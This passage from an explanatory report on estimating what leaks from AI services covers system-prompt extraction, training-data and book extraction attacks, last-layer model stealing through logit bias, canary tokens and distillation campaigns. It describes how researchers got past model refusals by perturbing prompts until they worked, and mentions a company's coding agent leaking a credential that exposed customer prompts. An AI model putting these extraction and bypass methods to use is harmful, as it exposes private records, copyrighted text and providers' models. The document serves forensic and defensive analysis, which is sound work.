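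This protection reduces the number of tasks the assistant completes. FIDES works well when the model can plan its steps without reading the private text, as in "send this report to Maria", or when a short extracted answer is enough. If the request is "do whatever the email asks", the main model has to read the email. Its later actions then carry the email's label, and the system may block them. CaMeL, a related design from researchers at Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. That loss seems acceptable for an assistant with access to confidential contracts, but a company whose users mostly give open-ended instructions may judge differently.

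The labels also have to be correct. If someone marks a confidential contract as public, the system will release it. Labels can't be added after a breach, because by then the model has already read everything together. An investigator can use the labels only if the system recorded which variables the main model opened.

### Recovering system instructions

Operators usually give an assistant standing instructions, often called a *system prompt*. These may describe the assistant's role, list forbidden subjects or explain how to use internal tools. Unlike retrieved documents, they are part of every context, so an adversary can try to extract them with every query.

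Attempts to extract a model's instructions often succeed. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2024), Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito tested simple text-based attacks on 11 language models and recovered the instructions with high probability. Telling a model to keep its instructions secret is therefore weak protection. The attacker also has to know whether the recovered text is real, since models can invent plausible instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing the results of several attacks helps, because the results tend to match when the text is real and differ when it is invented.

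A defender has the true text and can compare it with the logged answers. Suppose the instructions contain 400 words. One answer repeats 120 of them in long stretches, and a later answer repeats 150, of which 50 were also in the first. The adversary received at least 220 words, or 55 percent. The count should exclude stock phrases such as "You are a helpful assistant", which a model might write without having seen them in its instructions. Comparing the same answers with the instructions of an unrelated product shows how much overlap arises by chance.

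An adversary may also have asked the model to translate the instructions, encode them, or give them a few words at a time. The defender should translate or decode such answers and join the pieces before comparing them with the original instructions. A search for exact matches would miss a French translation, even one that disclosed every rule. If the adversary extracted hidden reasoning, the defender should check that too, because models often restate their instructions there.

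Instructions can also leak through a model's behavior. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes a model trained to reconstruct hidden prompts from ordinary answers, without asking for the prompt or using a jailbreak. An adversary with a few hundred answers from a customer-service assistant could often work out much of its prompt by hand. If the assistant always offers a refund below $50 and never above it, the adversary can infer the rule.

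The upper bound on what the adversary learned is therefore all of the instructions once it has received one answer of reasonable length. Finding no copied text in the log may lower the estimate, but it doesn't show that the instructions stayed secret. Operators should write instructions assuming that users will read them, and should never include passwords or keys.

### Files missing from the audit log

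These upper bounds hold only if the log recorded every document the model read, and logs in commercial products have not always done so. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's files, could summarize a file without recording the access in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but told Korman it had no plans to notify customers.

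For a breach before the correction, the upper bound is therefore every file the adversary's account had permission to read, as it was for a mailbox missing a day of records. If the text of the answers survives, the investigator can at least search it for material from files the log doesn't list.

A customer's log can also be complete up to the point where data leave the customer's systems but not show what happens next. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a service for routing AI requests that forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace of other providers without telling its customers. The customers' own records couldn't have shown this. Dragos discovered the forwarding through the false credentials in its test prompts.

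### Planted markers

A *canary token* is a false secret used as an alarm, such as a password for an empty account or a web address that appears in only one document. No honest user has a reason to use it, so if somebody does, the defender learns that they have read the document. NVIDIA notes that such tokens can go unused for months, need almost no maintenance and, if well placed, cause few false alarms. Canary tokens also work without the provider's log and without anyone at the provider noticing a breach.

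Dragos sent AI services two million prompts containing markers of this kind. Each secret was sent in only one prompt, to one service, so if someone used it, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read and which service had received it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the company's own report, says that three providers had been breached and that zero-retention settings had been ignored.

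According to The Hacker News, the largest breach involved about 200 such markers, all access keys for Amazon's cloud service, each sent in a single request to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The intruder stole every request that Dragos sent in those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model ran, so the intruder must have been copying traffic as it arrived.

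Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports Dragos's view that the intruders almost certainly also copied the ordinary customers' requests that the provider was handling at the same time. The numbers support this view, because if the intruders had taken only a random 98 percent of all requests, they would have had less than a 2 percent chance of taking 200 out of 200 planted ones. This reasoning applies only to the periods in question, whose limits Dragos presumably drew from the thefts themselves. Only the theft of the planted requests has been demonstrated, so the claim about customers remains an estimate, though a strong one.

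None of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos reported it. The gateway OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which serves one model from one provider. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of these withdrawals were precautionary and that the company notified every customer who might have been affected. That group is an upper bound on the customers actually affected, and notifying all of them seems right when the stolen prompts may contain working passwords.

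Markers also appeared in a leak at Together AI, which runs models for other businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company's coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of prompts. An intruder downloaded samples from the store, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. According to Together AI's *Security event* (2026), the leak affected a subset of prompts from June and July. The decoys prove that someone took prompts, but finding out how many other customers the leak affected would require the contents of the store.

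### What a triggered marker proves

Someone has to choose to use a stolen key, but software often opens web addresses automatically. Dragos found that systems at an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had visited the addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports a statement from MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some requests and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties. If that is correct, a visit to one of those addresses showed that the monitoring system had processed the prompt and wrongly kept the address, but not that anybody had stolen the prompt.

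Other visits are harder to explain as routine monitoring. Someone posted one of the secret addresses in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt that contained it. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The Hacker News reports that whoever posted the address must have been reading a stored copy of the full prompt, because Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters.

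The thieves in this test copied prompts from inside the services that handled them. An adversary with only query access sees just the model's output, so a marker in a private document works only if the model repeats it. In the contract example, the false password at the end of the passage has nothing to do with penalties, so a paraphrase would leave it out even if the adversary learned everything else on the page.

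Defenders can plant markers that answers are more likely to include, such as a different false contact name in each contract. If the name appears in a logged answer, it identifies the document, and if someone later writes to the contact's email address, it shows that the information left the company. Using a different contact name in each copy of a document would also show which copy the adversary saw. However, honest employees may also receive the false contact, and some will probably write to it.

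### What silence from a marker doesn't prove

Suppose a company has 1,000 documents, 50 of which each contain a unique false key that sets off an alarm when used, and an adversary copied 40 documents in full without regard to their contents. There is about a 12 percent chance that none of the 40 contained a key. If the adversary tried every key it found, the absence of an alarm would therefore be fairly good evidence against a theft of this size. A company that had put the chance of such a theft at 50 percent could lower it to about 11 percent.

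But an adversary who wanted the contracts may have no interest in the keys. If it had only a 30 percent chance of trying any given key, the chance of silence after the same theft rises to about 54 percent, and the company's estimate of the probability of theft falls only from 50 to 35 percent. If the adversary recognizes the keys as decoys or is too careful to use them, silence is no evidence. The company has to guess how the adversary would behave, so this calculation gives only an estimate.

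A lack of alerts is also weaker evidence against a leak in the first few weeks. The address posted on Feishu had gone unused for 24 days, and one large US provider was still visiting another of Dragos's addresses more than two months after a single request. A company that checks its markers a week after a breach and then closes the investigation may miss a later alert.

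## Which training data the logged outputs reveal

Retrieval logs and planted markers help an investigator trace private text that reached a model through its context. Text that the model memorized in training can't be traced this way, so the investigator has to recognize it in the model's answers. If the answers are missing, the investigator has to estimate how likely they were to contain it.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes *memorization*, in which a model's parameters store a piece of training text in some form, from *extraction*, in which the model reproduces that text in an answer. Someone with only query access learns nothing about the stored text until the model reproduces it.

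### The first extraction attacks

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an adversary could extract memorized text by querying a model. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that the model rated as unusually likely. Of those, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data, according to a blog post quoted in Schneier's *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (2021). Some of the extracted text appeared in only one training document. In an example from Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 responded to the prompt "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg" with a real person's name, phone number, email address and physical address.

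Chatbots can also reveal training data, although training them to reply as assistants rather than continue whatever text they receive seemed to make them safer. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that got around this training by asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model began to produce other text, a small part of which was copied verbatim from its training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use. A later version of the 2023 paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples.

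### Extracting whole books

More recent studies have focused on books, partly because authors are suing AI companies over them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each step they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

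Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. Passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1 percent chance of reproducing made up 91 percent of the first Harry Potter book. That share was 25 percent for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4 percent for Pythia 12B. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, it was below 0.4 percent for every model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from the whole book collection, so a low average is weak evidence about any particular author's book.

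Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, attacked four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly, then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers re-sent the instruction with random changes to its spelling and word order until one version worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

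| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. They tried 13 books, and most runs recovered 10 percent or less. As a check, they also tried a novel published after the models' training had ended, and the attack failed at the first step. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of chapter one, so it may have memorized more of the book than the test recovered. All four models are now more than a year old, and a provider would have to repeat the test on whichever model the adversary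 used.

Adversaries who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) may extract more of its training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of some of those books.

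Cooper's paper criticizes this result because the percentage counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and a model can produce many such matches by rearranging words from the summary. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the objection. In their main test on unfamiliar authors, 77 percent of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. But the fine-tuned models also reproduced single passages of more than 460 words, and runs of 50 words or more covered 69 percent of the children's novel *Coraline*. A summary could not have supplied matches that long. The overall percentage is unreliable, but fine-tuning clearly brought out memorized text that the ordinary chatbot did not produce.

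An investigator should find out whether the adversary's account could fine-tune the model. If it could, a test of the ordinary chatbot will understate what the adversary could extract.

### Searching the training data for every answer

A provider that kept the answers can compare them directly with the training data. The best-documented tool for this is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

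The search uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the training data were "the cat sat", the sorted list would be "cat sat", "sat", "the cat sat". If an answer contains "cat slept", that phrase belongs between "cat sat" and "sat" in the list. The entry that shares the most opening words with it must be one of those two neighbors, so the longest match is "cat". One lookup therefore finds the longest match starting at a given word of the answer. It takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part of the list left to search.

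OLMoTrace does this for each token in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. On a server with 64 virtual processors, it took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer, for answers of about 458 tokens. At that speed, one server would need nearly two days for 16,000 answers of 1,000 tokens and about five years for 16 million, though a provider can divide the work among many servers.

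An investigator would have to change some of OLMoTrace's settings, which suit curious users rather than breach investigations. To keep the display simple, OLMoTrace shows only the rarest matches, at most about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It also ends each match at the end of a sentence, so a copied page shows up as many short matches. The investigator should keep all the matches and join those that follow one another in the same document. The investigator should also join consecutive answers, because an attacker may extract a long text in pieces. In the attack on Claude, Ahmed and colleagues limited each answer to 250 tokens because longer ones triggered refusals.

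The index also makes private details in the training data easier to find, as Liu and colleagues warn. The provider should restrict access to the index as strictly as access to the transcripts.

### False alarms

Many matches between a model's output and a text don't show that the model trained on that text, because people often write the same phrases. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such matches occur with OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar ones written after its training ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its continuation matched the original.

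For continuations of 10 tokens, the model matched 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, which it couldn't have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore good prediction. For 50 tokens, it matched 0.74 percent of the training passages and 0.04 percent of the new ones, and the only new passage it matched contained older text. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction.

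That rule is too strict for some of the secrets that matter most in a breach, such as phone numbers and access keys. An investigator can search for these whatever their length, but has to allow for chance matches. If the training data contain 10 million of the 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, about one invented number in a thousand will match one in the data, so a log with 5,000 invented numbers will produce about five false matches. A match is unlikely to be a coincidence if the answer also gives the right name next to the number. A long random key doesn't need this supporting evidence, because it is very unlikely to match by chance.

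A genuine match may also point to the wrong document. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. If a confidential memo quotes the same verses, a search will flag the memo even though the adversary learned nothing about it. The investigator should set aside any match that also appears in public sources.

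### Text that an exact search misses

A test that counts only exact copies can miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data. For 1.42 percent of the passages, the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing the passage exactly. When they allowed up to five changes in 50 tokens, the share rose to at least 2.57 percent. Some of the changes were as slight as an extra space after a dash.

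An investigator can catch most of these by joining matches that lie close together. Ahmed and colleagues first joined matches separated by no more than two words and dropped any result shorter than 20 words. They then joined the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and kept those of at least 100 words. For a breach involving short records, the 100-word minimum would have to be much lower.

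This method fails when the text is reworded more heavily. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the code into short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

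As with system instructions, the investigator has to decode or translate some answers before searching them. The queries often show which ones, because the adversary has to ask for a translation or an encoding. Translating an answer back rarely restores the original wording, so someone has to compare the meaning, which is slow, and people can disagree about the result. Names, dates and amounts usually stay recognizable in translation, so it helps to compare them first.

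### Replaying the prompts when the answers are gone

If the provider kept the queries but not the answers, the investigator can estimate what the answers contained by using the method in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024). Earlier tests ran a prompt once, with the model always choosing its most likely token, and recorded whether the output matched the training text. Such a test can miss text that real users would get. In one of the paper's examples, the model's most likely choice was wrong at a single token, so the test failed, but with ordinary random sampling the model produced the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time.

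They call a passage *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n independent tries produce it at least once with probability p or more. If a single try succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a prompt has a probability q = 0.001 of producing a passage on each try, a thousand tries give a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once, and reaching 90 percent takes about 2,300. The investigator can find q without running the prompt thousands of times by feeding the model the prompt followed by the passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the passage's tokens.

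To turn a log into an expected disclosure, the investigator does this for every sensitive record and every logged query. If query j returns record r with probability q_rj, the expected number of records disclosed is

Σ_r (1 − Π_j (1 − q_rj))

Suppose an adversary sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model that had memorized 500 customer records. Each of 20 records had a 1 percent chance of appearing in any one response, each of another 80 had a 0.1 percent chance, and each of the remaining 400 had a 0.001 percent chance. The adversary almost certainly received all of the first 20, probably about 51 of the next 80, and about 4 of the rest, for an estimated total of about 75 records. The provider can also calculate the probability that each customer's record was exposed, which helps it decide whom to notify.

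The multiplication works only if the passage comes at the start of the answer and is word for word. Otherwise the investigator has to sample many answers. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculate that it takes about 300 samples to be fairly sure of seeing an output that has a 1 percent probability, and about 100,000 to measure a probability of 0.1 percent reliably. Their shortcut follows the 20 most likely continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. It takes about as much computation as 20 samples and gives a lower limit on the probability of a close copy. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the probability was 14 percent for an exact copy and at least 72 percent for a close one.

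Long conversations are harder to replay. In the attacks on commercial models, every query after the opening stage was just a request to continue, so its meaning depended on answers that the log no longer contains. The investigator has to restart each conversation from the beginning, and an early refusal or divergent answer changes the rest of the conversation. The replay also has to use the same model and settings, for the reasons given in the discussion of logging.

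Sometimes even the prompts are missing, and the logs contain only a count of queries or tokens. The investigator can then run known attacks up to the same count and see what training data they extract. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that small changes to a prompt extract different text, and that combining several attacks can double the amount extracted.

Much of the text a model memorizes is impractical to extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have seen. By that comparison, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the older book, but only 12.3 percent was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. Some of the remaining passages would have taken longer than the age of the universe to appear. A provider would therefore greatly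 exaggerate the breach if it reported everything its model had memorized as disclosed.

### Whether the adversary knows which records are real

A model can output a real record without the adversary knowing that it is real. Suppose an answer lists ten customers with their addresses, and the model memorized three of the entries and made up seven. The defender can look up the entries in the training data and count three disclosures, but all ten look equally convincing to the adversary.

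In the GPT-2 attack, Carlini and colleagues chose 1,800 samples without consulting the training data, and about one in three contained text copied from it. An adversary who did the same would have had a list that was about one third correct, but wouldn't have known which samples contained copied text. Choosing the samples also required the model's probabilities, which many services don't return.

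An adversary can often check a record by other means. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues point out that anyone can test a phone number or a credit card number. A web search is enough to confirm public text, but then the adversary could have found the text without the model. Private records with no outside check are the hardest to confirm, and often the most damaging if real.

*Membership tests* use a model's behavior to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest test checks whether the model assigns the text unusually high probability. Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the probability that it scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

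By this measure, the tests do badly on large models. *CheckMIABench* (2026) ran five published tests on OLMo 7B and got scores between 0.49 and 0.52. The two sets of texts were matched so closely that programs with no access to the model couldn't separate them either. The matching matters because a test can score well just by picking up on the fact that one set is older than the other. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, includes a deliberately unmatched version to measure this effect.

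Stronger tests require training many extra models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this for models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Few adversaries with only query access could do the same for a large commercial model.

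Records used in fine-tuning are somewhat easier to recognize. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.49 to 0.59 for older tests. The best of these tests flagged 17.5 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the others. If an adversary thought a record was equally likely to be real or invented, a positive result would raise the probability that it was real to only about 64 percent.

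These scores are for training texts in general, most of which the model never memorized. An adversary who has extracted a long passage can judge more reliably whether it came from the training data. If several unrelated prompts produce the same 50 tokens, the passage is probably real, since invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, so the adversary may still be unsure about a single address or diagnosis.

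I think defenders should count every real record that the model emitted as disclosed, even if the adversary cannot yet tell which records are real. The adversary keeps the transcript and may find a way to check it years later. The provider should also be careful about what it publishes, because a public notice that lists the exposed records, or even indicates which answers were accurate, would give the adversary the confirmation it lacks.

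### Why a clean search is not an upper bound

A long match between a logged answer and a private training document shows that the adversary received at least that text, as does a shorter match that chance can't explain. Replaying the logged prompts gives an estimate of what leaked, and running known attacks gives a looser estimate because the real adversary may have used better prompts. A membership test doesn't add to the defender's count of leaked text, because the defender already knows what was in the training data, but it helps the defender judge what the adversary could recognize as training data.

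If the search finds nothing, the minimum disclosure is zero and the maximum is unchanged. The adversary may have received a paraphrase, a translation or a record too short for the search to flag. The index may also be missing part of the training data. Lowering the required match length finds more real disclosures but also more false alarms, and no setting covers every way of expressing the same fact.

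For some people, the investigator can put an upper bound on what the model disclosed by searching the training data for their records instead of searching the logged answers. If a customer's contract appears nowhere in the training data, whether as a copy, an extract or a summary in somebody's email, the model can't have memorized it, and no answer can have disclosed it from memory. This search requires a complete index of the training data, including data from every later round of training. Many providers train on web pages and licensed books but not on their business customers' files, so one search could rule out disclosure from memory for most of those customers.

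The replay probabilities can rule out that the adversary received a training record in one exact wording. If none of a million logged queries had more than a 1 in 10^21 chance of producing a certain paragraph, the adversary almost certainly never received that paragraph word for word. It may still have received the same facts in other words. That risk is limited only if the provider trained the model with differential privacy or the whole transcript is too short to hold the record.

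## How much of the model's ability was copied

A transcript that contains no private documents or memorized text can still help an adversary copy the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish between adversaries who want fidelity and those who want accuracy. An adversary who wants fidelity tries to reproduce the model's output on every input, for instance by recovering its parameters. One who wants accuracy needs only a model that does the same job about as well. A defender can calculate from the log whether the adversary could have recovered the model's last layer, but can only estimate how much of the model's ability was copied.

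### Recovering the last layer from logits

A language model converts its context into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get the logits:

z = W g

Here g is the hidden state, a list of h numbers, and z is the list of logits. The number h is the model's *hidden width*, which is usually a few thousand, much smaller than the vocabulary. Providers often keep the width secret because it gives a rough idea of the model's size.

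Every list of logits is a linear combination of the h columns of W, so the lists lie in a space with at most h dimensions. Take a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden state (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 1, 3, 1), and (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4, −2). The third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is their difference. A third answer of (3, 4, 7, −1) adds no new dimension because it is the sum of the two earlier answers. An outsider who finds that every further answer is also a combination of those two can infer that the width is 2.

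For a real model, the outsider puts the logits from n different contexts into the columns of a matrix Q. Then

Q = W H

where the columns of H are the hidden states. The *rank* of Q, meaning the number of its columns that are independent of one another, can't exceed h. It grows with each new answer until it reaches h and then stops, which reveals the width. The answers also determine W up to a linear change: the outsider obtains W G, where G is some unknown h × h matrix. The logits can't reveal G, because a model with the last layer W G and hidden states G⁻¹ g would give exactly the same ones.

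Commercial services didn't return complete logits, but some returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fifth, reference token. They repeated this for other tokens to get the full list of logits. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models.

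| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

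OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack had cost about a tenth as much when one query could use both a logit bias and log probabilities. The bias mattered more than the log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues could recover logits without log probabilities, from the chosen tokens alone, with fewer than four queries per logit, but all their attacks needed some form of bias.

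### Computing the rank from the log

A provider that logged the log probabilities it sent, along with any biases, can run the same calculation on the adversary's answers. If the rank equals the model's width, the adversary could have recovered the last layer up to the unknown matrix G. If the width is 8,192 but the adversary obtained complete logits for only 5,000 contexts, the rank is at most 5,000. The adversary may then know that the width is at least 5,000, but can't determine the rest of the layer from these answers. Like the row-space test for a database, this calculation gives an upper bound on what the adversary could have learned, but it covers only this method. An adversary could still estimate the width in other ways, such as from response times.

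Rounding makes almost any large matrix look as though its columns are all independent, so the investigator computes singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. GPT-2 Small has a nominal width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions. A defender should therefore compare the rank of the answers the adversary collected with the rank of a large sample of the model's own logits, rather than with the width in the design documents.

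Most logs contain only partial lists of logits, such as those for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The adversary can't learn anything about W from these by linear algebra alone. If the hidden state has 8,192 numbers, almost any other matrix could have produced the same 20 logits. The adversary can narrow W down only by using contexts for which it saw more logits than there are numbers in the hidden state. The investigator can therefore count how many different tokens' logits the adversary obtained for each context. An attack would be easy to spot, because the adversary has to send the same prompt thousands of times with different biases.

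Adding noise to the logits protects the matrix better than it protects the width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the calculation still returned 64 even when the noise was about as large as the logits.

In a trillion-parameter model with a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 131,072, the last layer has about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layers below, and Khilar argues that many of the parameters in those layers can't be recovered at all. In a toy network with one more layer, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. Khilar has no proof that this holds for realistic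 models, but a copier who only wants the model's abilities doesn't need those parameters.

### What investigators have counted

Researchers call the model that a copier trains by distillation the *student*. Suppose an answer consists of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the original model chose. With enough examples, the student starts to answer new prompts in a similar way. A copier can also have the original model grade the student's attempts or write practice tasks for it.

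The largest published count comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot AI (more than 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (more than 150,000). Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Deciding which exchanges to count can't have been simple, because one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

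The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what each company gained. DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a rubric. A grade may take a few tokens and a coding session may take many thousands, but a reliable grader can be valuable for training, so DeepSeek's campaign wasn't necessarily the least useful even though it was the smallest. A better indication of what MiniMax valued is that it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release during the campaign.

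OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to collect protected reasoning, the record of a model's working that the service withholds from users. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

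That is an average of four prompts per user over the two days, compared with about 670 exchanges per account in Anthropic's count. Such users would hardly have triggered a limit on individual accounts. Johnson gives no figure for how many prompts succeeded, how much reasoning the users obtained or how many prompts they sent on other days. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the activity was connected. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this. At 1,000 tokens per prompt, the 16,000 prompts would have produced 16 million tokens, about a thousandth of the total from 16 million exchanges of that length.

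*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, covers a longer period. It accuses six companies (the three that Anthropic named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. It also says the companies saved significant time and money, but doesn't estimate how much.

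The advisory is less reliable about which answers went into which model. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but an investigator couldn't use this list to work out how much of R1's ability came from Claude.

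### Warnings based on the queries

Researchers who study smaller models have tried to estimate, from the queries alone, how much of a model a user has copied. Manish Kesarwani and colleagues (2018) built a monitor for decision trees, models that sort inputs into groups by a series of simple tests. One of their methods measures how much of the range of possible inputs a user's queries have covered. Suppose a bank's model divides loan applicants into 20 groups by age and income and gives everyone in a group the same decision. A user whose queries fell into 15 of the groups has seen the decisions for those 15. The monitor can also measure the combined coverage of several users who may be working together.

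A language model has no such list of groups. An investigator can sort the logged prompts by subject, which shows what the adversary was trying to collect, but the prompts can cover a subject more or less fully. In the campaigns that Anthropic describes, the warning sign was a concentration of similar prompts. Tens of thousands of variations on a request to act as an expert data analyst, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, suggest that somebody is building a training set, even though a single such request looks harmless.

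Adam Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring how much the answer to each query reveals about the training data. They used PATE, the design with voting teachers described earlier, in which an answer reveals little when nearly all the teachers agree and more when they split. The service would make users solve a computational puzzle before each answer, and the puzzle would get harder as the total information revealed to them grew. In tests on image classifiers, this multiplied some attackers' computing work by up to 100, while honest users' work at most doubled.

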